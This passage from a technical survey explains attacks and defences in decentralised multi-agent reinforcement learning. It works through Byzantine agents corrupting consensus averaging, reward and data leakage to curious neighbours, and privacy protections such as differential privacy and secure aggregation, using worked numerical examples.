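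The first theorem assumes fixed policies. With probability 1, every agent's critic and reward model converge to those that agent $j$ would learn alone, so the other agents' rewards don't affect the result. The proof first shows that all the parameters stay bounded. Agent $j$ then converges because it is an ordinary single learner, and averaging removes the differences between its parameters and the others'. In the second theorem, the agents also update their policies, which converge to a point where the gradient computed from agent $j$'s estimates is zero. The honest agents therefore reach a local optimum of the attacker's objective, as nearly as the estimates allow, without agent $j$ needing access to their policies.

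The theorems make much the same assumptions as the 2018 proof, including linear critics. They also assume exactly one malicious agent, which sends the same parameters to all its neighbours. These limits on the attacker don't make the result less worrying, because an agent that could send different parameters to different neighbours would have more options.

Figura and colleagues also ran a simulation with neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover. Five agents moved on a 6-by-6 grid, and each had its own target square. Each agent's penalty was its distance from its target plus the number of agents it collided with. Every agent could communicate with every other and gave all five critics equal weight. After 200 episodes, all five agents reached their targets when there was no attacker, but only the attacker reached its target when there was one.

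In this example, the attacker's reward depended on its own position and collisions and ignored the honest agents' targets. The honest agents failed because they learned nothing about reaching those targets. An attacker could do more harm by making up a reward that rises when the others fail.

The attacker succeeded despite being outnumbered four to one, and a larger team offers more agents to attack. If an attacker has a 1% chance of taking control of each of 12 agents, it has an 11% chance of controlling at least one, which is enough for the attack to work. A central controller with the same 1% chance of being taken over would be safer, although it is also a more attractive target.

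Benjamin and Abate's copying scheme has a similar weakness. They acknowledge that agents could broadcast false information about their policies, but they didn't test what happens when agents do. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so a true score can't exceed 10. If a malicious agent attaches a score of 10 to a useless policy and $\tau = 1$, an agent whose other options score 4, 5 and 6 adopts the useless policy 97% of the time. The agent will discover the true score in the next iteration, but the attacker can then send another false one. Agents could defend themselves by trying out a policy before they adopt it, but this would take extra steps.

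### Discarding extreme values

The most common defence is *trimmed averaging*. The designer chooses $F$, the largest number of malicious agents the team should tolerate. In each round, an agent discards the $F$ highest of the received values above its own and the $F$ lowest of those below it. If there are fewer than $F$ values on either side, it discards all the values on that side. It then averages the rest with its own value. For a critic, it does this separately for each parameter.

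Suppose five agents all communicate with each other. Four are honest and hold 0, 3, 5 and 12, and the fifth always sends 30. With $F = 1$, all four honest agents discard the 30. Three of them also discard the 0, because it is the lowest value they receive, and move to 6.67. The agent that started at 0 moves to 5 and then joins the others at 6.67. Plain averaging would have taken the team to 30, so the defence works well here. But the attacker still shifts the result away from the honest agents' initial average of 5, by making the others discard an honest value.

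The defence fails on the line of three agents. Agent 1 holds 9 and receives only agent 2's value of 0, which it discards as the lowest. Agent 2 discards the attacker's 30 and averages its own 0 with agent 1's 9. In the following rounds, agent 1 stays at 9 and agent 2 moves towards 9. The attacker has no influence, but agent 1 alone now determines the outcome, even though it follows the rule.

Trimmed averaging therefore needs a well-connected graph. Lee and Panagou (2026) note in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that many of these methods require *(2F + 1)-robustness*. ("Byzantine" describes a participant or link that may misbehave in any way.) A graph is $(2F + 1)$-robust if, for every two groups of agents with no members in common, at least one group contains an agent with at least $2F + 1$ neighbours outside that group.

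To tolerate one malicious agent, a network must meet a condition: for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group must contain an agent with three or more neighbours outside that group. If every agent can communicate with every other, a team needs five agents to meet this condition, and nine to tolerate two malicious agents. A ring of any size fails, because when it is cut in half, each agent has at most one neighbour in the other half. A 10-by-10 grid with joined edges also fails, even though every agent has four neighbours, because when it is cut into two blocks of five columns, each agent has at most one neighbour in the other block. Robots with short-range radios tend to form networks like these.

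The condition is also hard to check. Twenty agents can form about 1.7 billion pairs of separate groups, and each extra agent roughly triples the number. Lee and Panagou point out that the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large graph.

*Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2021) develops a defence for the attacked actor-critic, with at most $H$ malicious agents. The honest agents stay connected after each has dropped some neighbours, and the method can work with a fairly high proportion of malicious agents. Its proof assumes that the malicious agents' policies change slowly and eventually converge. A real attacker has no reason to do this, and the paper's experiments drop the assumption.

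All of these defences work only if the number of malicious agents stays below a limit. In an open team, such as cars that meet at a junction, an attacker could exceed that limit by joining several times under different names. Somebody has to check identities, which may bring back a central authority.

### What honest but unusual agents lose

An honest agent with rare information sends extreme values too. Suppose four pumping stations have a reward of 0 and the fifth, the only one beside a flood, has a reward of 30. The true average is 6. With $F = 1$, the four stations discard the 30 and stay at 0. The fifth discards one of the zeros it receives, averages the rest with its own value and moves to 7.5. Its value falls by three quarters every round, so the team ends up at 0.

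This is a serious drawback when few agents are rewarded for the team's main task. In Li and He's version of the landmark task, only agent 1 had that reward. If its teammates averaged critics and discarded extreme values, they might never learn that landmarks matter.

Better filtering can't fully solve this problem. A malicious agent could follow the protocol perfectly with an invented reward of 30 and send the same messages as the honest station beside the flood. It is therefore generally impossible to evaluate the honest agents' average reward exactly when some agents may be malicious. A controller has the same problem if it can't verify the rewards that agents report, but it receives all the reports together, so it can discard extreme values without needing a robust communication graph.

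### Checking messages against other copies

In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, Lee and Panagou (2026) obtained stronger guarantees by assuming a weaker attacker. Their agents average tables of $Q$ values and are all honest, but an attacker can change or block messages on up to $F$ links in each round of communication.

Each agent sends its value to its neighbours, who pass it on to their own neighbours. If an attacker can alter messages on up to $F$ links per round, an agent accepts a value only when at least $3F + 1$ identical copies arrive under the same sender's name. In the first round, the attacker can mislead up to $2F$ agents, since each link has two ends. In the second round, the attacker can alter up to $F$ of the copies sent to any one receiver. At most $3F$ copies are therefore false, so $3F + 1$ matching copies must include a genuine one. With one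 attacked link per round, an agent needs four matching copies.

This check avoids the bias of trimmed averaging, in which agents discard extreme values. With trimming, agent 2 may use agent 1's value while agent 1 discards agent 2's, as on the line of three. The check keeps the exchange mutual, and agents accept an extreme value from an honest agent if enough copies confirm it. Lee and Panagou prove that the agents reach the optimal values with probability 1. In their simulations, earlier defences failed under the same attacks.

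The paper from September extends the result to the networked actor-critic with linear critics. Attacked and unattacked teams converge to the same result, whereas earlier defences guarantee only that they end up near each other, at a distance that is hard to calculate. The required graph condition is quick to check, but it requires many overlapping neighbourhoods. Agents must also send many values. In the $Q$-learning method, an agent with 10 neighbours sends 10 values in the first round and up to 100 in the second.

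The check can't stop the attack that Figura and colleagues describe, because the malicious agent sends the same parameters to everyone and all the copies match. Some other methods don't need the robustness condition even when some agents are malicious, but according to Lee and Panagou they rely on a trusted central coordinator, so researchers have sometimes made networks of peers safer by adding a centre.

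An attacker may also bypass the messages. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) studies an outsider who changes the agents' actions before they take effect and their rewards before the agents receive them. Changing only one of the two can fail, even if the attacker knows the environment completely. Changing both can steer any agents whose average shortfall against their best policy in hindsight shrinks to zero, and the amount of tampering per step also shrinks towards zero. Liu and Lai analyse a version of this attack on V-learning, a decentralised algorithm, so removing the controller does not prevent it. But the attacker needs access to every agent's actions and rewards, which may be harder to get when the agents are on separate machines.

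### Bridges between groups

A network's shape can also give it a single point of failure. Suppose there are two groups of five agents. Agents within each group can all communicate with one another, but the groups are connected only through an eleventh agent, the bridge, which can communicate with all ten. The left group's rewards average 2, the right group's average 8 and the bridge's reward is 5, so the team average is 5.

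If the bridge crashes, the left group settles on 2 and the right group on 8. Both groups keep learning, which is better than stopping completely, but each now optimises only its own members' rewards. A malicious bridge can do more harm under plain averaging. If it sends 30 to the left group and −30 to the right, each group will converge to the number it receives.

Trimmed averaging stops this attack by cutting the groups off from each other. Once the left group has agreed on 2 and the right group on 8, everyone on the left discards an honest bridge's value of 5 as the highest, and everyone on the right discards it as the lowest. The groups never agree with each other, just as if the bridge had crashed. Extra links inside the groups don't help, because each member still has only one neighbour outside its group. To tolerate one malicious agent, the team would need at least three bridges.

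Lee and Panagou's check can also fail here. If the bridge had only one link into each group, its neighbours would receive a single copy of its value, but they need four.

Lone bridges are easy to find in a fixed graph by removing each agent in turn and checking whether the rest can still reach each other, but they are harder to avoid in practice. On a line of ten pumping stations, for example, all eight stations between the ends are bridges. If each is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of the eight is down 7.7% of the time. A single controller that is equally reliable and linked directly to every station would be down 1% of the time, even without a backup.

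## What can an agent work out from its neighbours' messages?

An agent may be able to learn other agents' private data just by doing some arithmetic on the true values it receives. Researchers call an agent *honest-but-curious* if it follows the protocol but tries to infer others' data. Such an agent is hard to catch because all its messages are correct, whereas a malicious agent has to send false values to steer the team.

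The three agents on a line, with rewards of 9, 0 and 3, show how little this takes. Agent 1 can exchange messages only with agent 2, which sends 0 in the first round and 4 in the second. Agent 1 knows that agent 2 averaged three values with equal weights. One was agent 1's own 9, one was the 0 it had already received, and the third is unknown:

$$4 = \frac{9 + 0 + x}{3}.$$

So $x$ is 3, and agent 1 has learned agent 3's exact reward without contacting it. Two messages are enough for agent 1 to learn every reward in the average, although the team needs many rounds to agree on that average.

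Suppose instead that a server collected the three rewards and sent back only the average. Agent 1 could then work out that the other two rewards add up to 3, but not what each one is. The server would know all three. The two arrangements expose the data to different observers, so anyone who claims that one is more private has to say which observer they mean.

### Solving for the whole network

El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet (2024), in *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning*, turned this calculation into a general attack by honest-but-curious agents. Every message in consensus averaging is a weighted sum of the agents' original values. If neighbour $v$ sends a value after $t$ rounds, the weights are row $v$ of the mixing matrix multiplied by itself $t$ times. An attacker that knows the matrix can therefore write each message as an equation. Agent 1's equations are

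$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\x_2\\x_3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}9\\0\\4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The attacker simplifies the equations by elimination and learns an agent's value whenever that value is the only unknown left in an equation. On a longer line, each new message adds information about the next agent along the line, so an attacker at the end of a line of $n$ agents needs $n-1$ messages to learn everyone's value. An agent's first contribution to the messages shrinks by two thirds with every extra link between it and the attacker, so rounding errors eventually hide the most distant agents' values.

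Some graphs hide the individual rewards of some agents. Suppose agent 2 has three neighbours, agents 1, 3 and 4, and there are no other links. Agents 3 and 4 are in identical positions, so every message from agent 2 gives their rewards the same weight. Agent 1 can learn that the two rewards add up to 10, but not whether they are 3 and 7 or 5 and 5. El Mrini and colleagues give examples of small graphs in which adding one agent exposes everyone's reward, and of others in which it hides the rewards of much of the team. They found no simple rule for telling which agents are safe. However, the table of weights doesn't depend on the private values, so a designer can run the elimination on a planned network before anyone joins it.

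The attacker must know the graph and the weights. El Mrini and colleagues consider this realistic, because links between hospitals or friends are often public, and every agent knows at least its own weights. Changing the links at every round doesn't stop an attacker that knows which links were in use. It may even help, because the attacker then receives values directly from more agents.

### From averages to training data

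Learning makes the equations harder to solve, because every agent updates its model before each round of averaging, and each update adds an unknown. El Mrini and colleagues therefore assume that an agent's *gradient*, the direction in which its data push the model's parameters, stays the same from round to round apart from random noise. The attacker can then look for the set of gradients that best fits all the messages.

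Once it has a gradient, it can try to recover the data behind it, which is called *gradient inversion*. A model with a single linear layer shows why this is possible. Let the output be $z = w\cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the private input, and let $L$ be the model's error. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,x,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}.$$

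Dividing the gradient for the weights by the gradient for the bias $b$ gives the input. If the gradient is (0.6, 1.5) for the weights and 0.3 for $b$, the input was (2, 5). For deeper networks, the attacker starts with invented data, computes their gradient and adjusts the data until this gradient matches the real one.

El Mrini and colleagues tested attacks by single agents on several graphs:

| Graph | Agents | What the agents computed | What one attacker recovered |
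|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook friends | 148 in the main example | An average | In most cases, a large majority of the values in its own community, and some from others |
| Marriage ties in 15th-century Florence | 15 | A simple image classifier | From most positions, a large share of the other families' images |
| Line, with the attacker at one end | 31 | A simple image classifier | Informative images from up to 28 links away |
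| The same line | 31 | A small neural network that reads handwritten digits | Accurate images from up to 26 links away |

When averaging was run on random graphs with one to three colluding attackers, the share of exposed agents rose with the number of links and the number of attackers. An attacker's number of neighbours strongly predicted how many other agents it could expose, with a rank correlation of 0.94 on both the random and the Facebook graphs.

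The line results show that distance alone does not protect an agent. But the conditions for attacking the classifiers were favourable, because each agent held only one image and the learning rates were 0.00001 or less. With larger learning rates, the gradients changed too much between rounds for accurate reconstruction. The attack on plain averaging does not have this weakness, because the values stay fixed while the agents average them.

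### Is a server safer than a network of peers?

*On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022) compares peer-to-peer learning with *federated learning*, in which users train a model on their own data and send their updates to a server. The server returns only the average of these updates. In the paper's peer-to-peer setting, users follow the protocol that Lian and colleagues tested on graphics processors, in which neighbours average their whole models.

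The main networks were a 36-user grid with joined edges, a 32-user social network, and random graphs in which each of 36 users had between 3 and 24 neighbours. The users trained image classifiers on standard image datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10, which the researchers divided among them at random. The researchers averaged the main comparisons over 16 runs, each with a randomly chosen attacker.

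In one test, Pasquini and colleagues used *membership inference*, in which an attacker guesses whether a record was in someone's training data. The attacker can do this because models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on. An honest-but-curious peer guessed more accurately than an honest-but-curious federated user, even though the models compared were equally overfitted. The difference disappeared only when the peers' models had become identical. The researchers attribute the extra risk to two features of peer-to-peer learning.

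**Each model mainly reflects a few users.** In a chain of five users who give equal weight to themselves and their neighbours, an update from user 2 reaches user 1 with a weight of 1/2, and one from user 5 with a weight of 1/54. A neighbour's model therefore depends mostly on its own data and that of the users next to it, whereas the server's average weights everyone's data equally. The problem grew worse on larger grids, where users are farther apart on average.

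A peer receives each neighbour's update separately, so an attacking peer can subtract the average of its other neighbours' models from a victim's model, leaving mostly the victim's own contribution. If the attacker also receives messages from all the victim's neighbours, it can calculate the model the victim held before its latest update. Subtracting that from the model the victim sent gives the victim's gradient, which the attacker can invert to reconstruct training data. Pasquini and colleagues recovered images this way from a batch of 16, using the same information that a server has when it receives each user's update.

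Extra links make each model reflect more users, and membership inference became less accurate as the random graphs grew denser. But each extra link also gives a potential attacker another separate update.

A malicious peer can also choose its message to control the victim's average. Suppose the victim averages its own value of 4, an honest neighbour's 2 and the attacker's message. If the attacker wants the result to be 10, it sends 24, because (4 + 2 + 24)/3 = 10. By doing the same with a whole model, the attacker can choose parameters that make the victim's next gradient unusually easy to invert. It also knows exactly which model the victim started from, so it can subtract that model from the victim's next message to isolate the update. If the attacker has to send its message before it receives the others, it can use the previous round's values. In a test, this version still controlled at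 least 98.7% of the victim's model.

| Observer | What it receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Federated user | The average of all updates | Guess membership from the shared model |
| Honest-but-curious server | Every user's separate update | Invert every user's gradient |
| Honest-but-curious peer | Its neighbours' separate models | Guess membership better than a federated user, and invert a neighbour's gradient if it has the right links |
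| Malicious peer | The same | With the right links, replace a neighbour's model and then invert the gradient |

Pasquini and colleagues conclude that no graph protects users against another participant better than federated learning does. This is convincing for the averaging methods they tested if the server is trustworthy, but it doesn't help a household that trusts its neighbours more than the grid company. The strongest attacks also require the attacker to have links to all the victim's neighbours. An attacker can arrange this in an open system where users choose their own contacts, but not in a network of pumping stations, where the pipeline's route determines the links.

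### Later studies narrow the finding

Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization*, reached the opposite conclusion for a different family of methods, in which users treat agreement as a constraint and solve the whole problem with ADMM (the technique behind MATRPO) or a close relative. They measured leakage by *mutual information*, which is how much an observer's uncertainty about the private data falls after seeing the messages. They proved that these methods leak no more than sending every user's gradient to a server.

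Decentralised training can leak less than centralised training because an attacker gets less direct information. It learns how a user's gradient changes between rounds, and the sum of several users' gradients. If one number in a gradient goes from 5 to 7 to 6, the attacker may learn only the changes of +2 and −1. In experiments with deep networks, the attacker's reconstructed images were worse than those from centralised training. With logistic regression, a much simpler model, the two approaches leaked about the same amount.

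Both results can be true because the two groups studied different things. Pasquini and colleagues studied averaging and stressed what other participants can learn. Yu, Li and colleagues left out averaging methods and used a centre with access to each gradient as their benchmark. Their proof also assumes secure channels while the network is being set up. It doesn't automatically cover MATRPO, where an agent's first likelihood ratios can reveal the relative sizes of its advantages.

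*Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning* (2024) also uses mutual information, together with practical attacks, and reports that decentralised learning generally leaks less in realistic conditions.

Touat, Nicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks*, object that both sides of this debate concentrated on fixed graphs. When each user had only two neighbours, letting users swap positions in the network during training made membership inference clearly less accurate. Swapping made little difference in densely linked networks. Sending each model to all neighbours instead of one at a time also lowered the risk. The risk rose when users had different kinds of data.

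This seems to contradict El Mrini and colleagues' warning that changing links can expose more agents because the two studies assume different observers. Touat and colleagues assume one that can already read every user's model at regular intervals, so it gains nothing from meeting new neighbours. Touat and colleagues show that good mixing makes each model less revealing, but they don't measure how many models an ordinary participant sees.

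Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) found in *When Topology Betrays Privacy* that colluding neighbours can recover individual agents' updates even if encryption lets each colluder see only a weighted sum. There must be at least as many colluders as agents whose updates they are trying to separate, and the colluders must receive different sums. If every agent is linked to every other with equal weights, all the colluders receive the same sum and the attack fails.

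### What carries over to reinforcement learning

All these experiments used supervised learning, in which each user has a fixed set of examples. Agents in reinforcement learning collect new data as their policies change, so their gradients probably vary too much for El Mrini and colleagues' attack on decentralised learning to work. Membership inference may also work less well against methods like MAPPO, which don't keep old data. Methods with a replay buffer do keep it, so their data is closer to a fixed training set.

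The attack on averaging works the same way whatever the averaged numbers represent. In DNA-MARL, for example, agents average their targets over several rounds, and the targets stay fixed during those rounds. An attacker that knows which links were working can set up the same equations, and every extra round that improves the average also gives the attacker another equation.

In one networked method, no attack is necessary. Benjamin and Abate's algorithm in *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (2025) estimates the team's average reward as follows:

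1. Each agent starts a list with its own reward and a unique identifier.
2. It broadcasts the list to its neighbours and adds any new entries from their lists to its own.
3. The agents repeat the broadcast for a set number of rounds, and each then averages the rewards on its list.

The identifiers ensure that no reward is counted twice. On the line of three, agent 1 has the exact average, 4, after two rounds, far sooner than with consensus averaging. It also has a list of each agent's reward. With more rounds, an agent's reward reaches agents further away, still labelled with its identifier. The method addresses Benjamin and Abate's objections to a central learner, but it would be a poor choice for competing companies because they would see one another's rewards.

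### Reading rewards from a critic

In the networked actor-critic of 2018, a neighbour can often calculate an agent's reward from the change in that agent's critic, although the method looks more private because agents send their critics and not their rewards. The following calculations use only the published update rule and have not been tested experimentally.

In the pumping-station example, all three critics started at 1, and station 1 sent station 2 a corrected critic of 1.8. Station 2 knows that two pumps were running and that the step size was 0.1, so it can compute station 1's temporal-difference error as

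$$\delta = \frac{1.8 - 1}{0.1\times 2} = 4.$$

Station 2 also knows the old and new estimates, 2 and 1, so it can work out that station 1's reward was 5 above its running average, which matches the true reward of 9 and average of 4. If the running average started from a known value such as zero, station 2 can track the average and recover every reward exactly. Otherwise, it can recover the rewards only up to an unknown constant that is the same for all of them.

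Station 2 can repeat this in every round. Station 1 has no other neighbours, so station 2 knows both critics that station 1 averages and can work out the result. Pasquini and colleagues' attacker had to meet this condition, and station 2 meets it automatically because of the shape of the pipeline.

Station 3's corrections are harder for station 1 to work out. Station 2's second message combines station 3's first correction with station 2's own second correction, and with a one-parameter critic station 1 can't separate the two. A critic with more parameters makes the attack easier. Each correction to a linear critic is the temporal-difference error multiplied by a list of features. Every agent sees the state and all the actions, so it can compute that list, and only the size of the correction is secret.

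Suppose the critic has two parameters, with features (2, 1) at the first step and (1, 3) at the second. After removing everything it knows and dividing by the step size, station 1 finds an unexplained change of (0, −5) in station 2's message. There is only one way to make this from the two lists:

$$(0,-5) = 1\times(2,1) - 2\times(1,3).$$

Station 2's second error was therefore −2. Station 3's correction reached station 1 with a weight of ⅓, so station 3's error was 3. By the same reasoning, an agent at the end of a line could track the rewards of ten others if the critic had 10 parameters, as in the larger of the 2018 simulations, and the features of successive steps differed enough.

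In these examples, Zhang and colleagues' agents can calculate each other's rewards, even though they don't need them. This weakens the claim that their updates preserve privacy.

### Working out rewards from behaviour

An observer may be able to infer an agent's rewards without seeing any messages. *Inverse reinforcement learning* takes a policy and searches for rewards that would make that policy the best choice. Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) include it among the main privacy attacks in their survey of security and privacy in reinforcement learning. The attacker can use a copy of the policy or estimate it by watching what the agent does.

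Suppose a robot can settle at site A or site B, where it earns $r_A$ or $r_B$ at every step, and it always chooses A. If both sites are equally far away, this shows only that $r_A$ is at least as large as $r_B$. If A is three steps further away and $\gamma = 0.9$, the delay reduces A's value to 0.729 of what it would otherwise be, so $r_A$ must be at least 1.37 times $r_B$, assuming positive rewards at both sites and none on the way. Each such choice narrows the range of possible rewards.

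In general, let $P_\pi$ be the table of probabilities for moving between states under the policy, $P_b$ the same table when the agent takes some other action $b$, and $R$ the list of rewards for being in each state. The policy is optimal if, for every $b$ and in every state,

$$(P_\pi - P_b)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0.$$

These conditions are linear in $R$, so standard software can solve them. They usually have many solutions, including a reward of zero everywhere, so the attacker needs an extra rule to choose among them.

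Policies with a bonus for random behaviour can reveal more. In the earlier example with rewards of 2 and 1, the best policy picked the first option with probability 0.73. An observer who counts the choices and knows the weight of the bonus can compute the difference between the rewards as $\log(0.73/0.27)$, which is about 1.

Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021), in *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, tested inverse reinforcement learning on 24 small grid worlds where a single agent crosses slippery ice to reach a goal. The attacker knew the environment and the trained policy, and looked for small rewards that made this policy better than the alternatives by a wide margin. The researchers trained policies with eight algorithms that add noise to protect private data, at several noise levels, and repeated each experiment ten times.

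The error in the reconstructed rewards didn't depend on the amount of noise. Prakash and colleagues conclude that protecting a policy with noise doesn't protect the rewards behind it. However, the reconstructions may have been inaccurate at every noise level, because an attacker can be far off even without noise if many rewards fit the same policy.

In a team, the attacker also has to account for what the agents are trying to maximise. An independent learner pursues its own reward, so its behaviour can reveal that reward directly. Agents trained with the 2018 actor-critic pursue the team's average reward. A household in such a team might charge its car at night because this helps its neighbours, even if it would prefer to charge in the evening. Inverse reinforcement learning would at best recover the team's goal from this behaviour. An attacker who wants to learn the household's own preferences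 would do better to study the critics it sends.

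## How can private data be protected, with or without a centre?

A household can stop its neighbours from working out its rewards by blurring what it sends or by keeping anyone from seeing its contribution separately. Blurring makes the team's results less accurate. Hiding the contributions keeps the results exact but takes more messages or computing, and the results can still reveal some private information.

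### Adding noise

*Differential privacy* limits how much one piece of private data can change what an observer sees. Let $M$ be a procedure that uses random noise, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of data that differ in one record. The procedure is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

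With $\epsilon = 0.1$, changing one record can make an output at most about 11% more likely. With $\epsilon = 1$, the limit is about 2.7 times as likely, and with $\epsilon = 3$, about 20 times. The small number $\delta$ allows for rare exceptions to these limits. The strength of the guarantee also depends on whether a "record" is one time step, a whole episode or all of an agent's data.

*DPMAC* (Zhao, Ze and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with a method called randomised response. Suppose each household has to report whether it is charging its car. It flips a coin and tells the truth on heads. On tails, it flips again and reports yes for heads or no for tails. The report is then true with probability 0.75, which gives $\epsilon = \log 3$, or about 1.1. If 40 of 100 households are charging, about 45 will say yes. Anyone who knows the rule can estimate the true number by subtracting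 the 25 expected random yeses and doubling the rest, which gives 40. This estimate is typically off by about 9 households. With 10,000 households, it is typically off by about 87, which is less than 1% of the total.

Agents can protect their rewards by adding random noise from a normal distribution. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 10, and each agent adds noise with a standard deviation of 20 before sending anything. By the formulas in *Muffliato* (Cyffers, Even and colleagues, 2022), this gives $\epsilon \approx 2.5$ with $\delta = 0.00001$. A trusted server could give the same guarantee with much less noise, because one reward changes the average of $n$ rewards by at most $10/n$. The server can compute the exact average and add noise with a standard deviation of $20/n$.

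| Agents | Typical error in the average if each agent adds noise | If a trusted server adds noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.002 |

An error of 11.5 makes the estimate useless to the three agents on a line, whose true average is 4. Adding noise is better suited to large groups, and much less noise is needed with a trusted server.

Learning also takes many rounds, and each one reveals a little more. *Privacy Preserving Gossip Learning* (2026) applies a standard rule that adds up the values of $\epsilon$, so 100 updates at 0.1 each give a total of 10. A tighter calculation exists for Gaussian noise, but keeping the same overall guarantee over 500 updates still takes about 22 times as much noise per update as a single update would need. Agents cannot avoid the resulting error by averaging for longer. *Differentially Private Consensus for Time-Delay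 Multi-agent Systems* (2026) cites an earlier proof that exact average consensus is impossible under differential privacy.

### What noise costs a team

Zhao and colleagues tested noisy messages between agents that communicate while acting. In their method, DPMAC, each agent learns an average message and a spread for each situation, draws a message at random from that distribution and adds noise to protect privacy. Because the agents train with this noise, senders can adjust their own randomness to it and receivers learn how much to rely on the messages.

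The researchers tested the methods on three particle-world tasks, with $\epsilon$ set to 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each step. Two older communication methods performed much worse with noise added to their messages. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, both did worse than MADDPG agents that exchanged no messages. DPMAC lost little return in most tests, and it beat the MADDPG agents on the landmark task and on a chase task at both 0.1 and 1.

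The results are less encouraging on the third task, where each agent knows only where the other agent's target is, so messages should matter most. DPMAC was far ahead of the silent agents without noise but only matched them with it, which suggests that the noise removed most of the benefit of communicating. Protecting a whole episode instead of a single step was harder still. With that protection, DPMAC fell behind the silent agents on the chase task at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and learned almost nothing at 0.01. The noise protects agents only from each other, because DPMAC uses MADDPG's controller, which collects everyone's data during training.

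Chen, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Privacy in Cooperative Multiagent Planning*, found a larger loss and a way to avoid most of it. Two agents had to pass each other through narrow corridors while sharing their positions. To protect its route, an agent sometimes reported a false position, chosen from those reachable from its last reported position. At $\epsilon = 1$, the team's success rate fell from 0.99 to 0.13. This drop is unsurprising because, by the paper's formula, an agent with five possible next positions reports the true one at most 26% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess.

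The researchers then computed new policies with a penalty for *total correlation*, a measure of how strongly the agents' behaviour is linked. These policies succeeded 92% of the time with the same noise. In a second task, where four servers had to coordinate their repairs, the new policies succeeded more than 87% of the time even under the strictest privacy setting. They also finished in 3 to 6 steps when messages were truthful, compared with 30 to 40 for the old policies, which made agents wait for their teammates to be in exactly the right state. Agents can therefore work well despite noise when a task has a good solution that hardly depends on messages, but some tasks have no such solution. The method also needs a trusted central planner that has a model of how each agent moves.

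There is little theory on private learning in teams. *QuACK* (2024) presents the first provably efficient method for teams with locally private rewards, but only for bandits, which are problems with repeated choices and no changing state. *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (Cong, Gan and colleagues, 2026) handles changing states and partial observations, but only for a single agent. Apart from a factor that depends on the privacy level, its algorithm needs no more data than the known minimum for learning without privacy.

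### When a network strengthens the guarantee

Passing noisy values through a network can hide them better, because other agents' noise gets mixed in. In the earlier graph, agent 2 is linked to agents 1, 3 and 4, and there are no other links. Each agent adds noise to its reward once, and then they average as usual. Agent 1 can work out only the total of agent 3's and agent 4's noisy rewards, so both agents' noise helps hide agent 3's reward. If 100 agents were in the position of agents 3 and 4, the noise in the total would have ten times the standard deviation of one agent's noise.

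There is no gain against agent 2, because it receives each noisy reward directly. There is also no gain on the line of three, because agent 1 can isolate agent 3's noisy reward just as it isolated the true one.

*Privacy Amplification by Decentralization* (2020) gave the first formal proof that removing the centre can improve privacy. For sums over $n$ participants, the privacy loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, though the gain is smaller if some participants collude. Cyffers and colleagues extended this to consensus averaging on any graph, with a separate guarantee for each pair of agents. For the same average privacy loss over all pairs, expander graphs come close to the accuracy of a trusted server. A ring is no better than having agents publish all their messages. Linking every agent to every other doesn't help if they average in synchronised rounds, because each agent then receives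 every noisy value directly. The best graphs for privacy are therefore those that average quickly with few links per agent, but short-range radios rarely allow them. An average over pairs can hide a weak guarantee between neighbours.

Some of the apparent trade-off between privacy and performance came from pessimistic estimates of privacy loss. *Unified Privacy Guarantees for Decentralized Learning via Matrix Factorization* (Bellet, Cyffers and colleagues, 2025) recalculated the guarantees for an existing training method without changing the method. The bound on privacy loss fell by up to a factor of ten for agents at most two links apart, and by a factor of at least a hundred for more distant agents.

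They also designed a method, MAFALDA-SGD, in which each agent partly cancels its earlier noise in later steps. On a supervised house-price prediction task with fixed data and a network of 148 Facebook users, its test error was 31% lower than that of existing private methods at the same $\epsilon$. The method plans the noise from a known schedule of when each record is used. Agents that collect new data as they learn would need a different schedule.

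### Computing a sum without revealing its parts

Noise can also cancel between agents. If agents 1 and 2 secretly agree on the number 5, one can add it to its value and the other subtract it, and their total stays the same. *Optimizing Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning with Generalized Correlated Noise* (2025) shows how to choose such noise to suit the communication graph and the mixing weights.

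*Secure aggregation* means computing a total without showing anyone its parts. One method is *additive secret sharing*, in which all the randomness cancels. In the earlier example, the three agents have rewards of 9, 0 and 3. They count on a dial numbered from 0 to 99, where 0 follows 99. Each agent splits its reward into three pieces by picking two numbers at random and choosing the third so that all three add up to its reward on the dial. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other agents.

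| | Piece held by agent 1 | Piece held by agent 2 | Piece held by agent 3 | Total on the dial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's reward | 41 | 85 | 83 | 9 |
| Agent 2's reward | 27 | 60 | 13 | 0 |
| Agent 3's reward | 72 | 15 | 16 | 3 |
| Subtotal | 40 | 60 | 12 | 12 |

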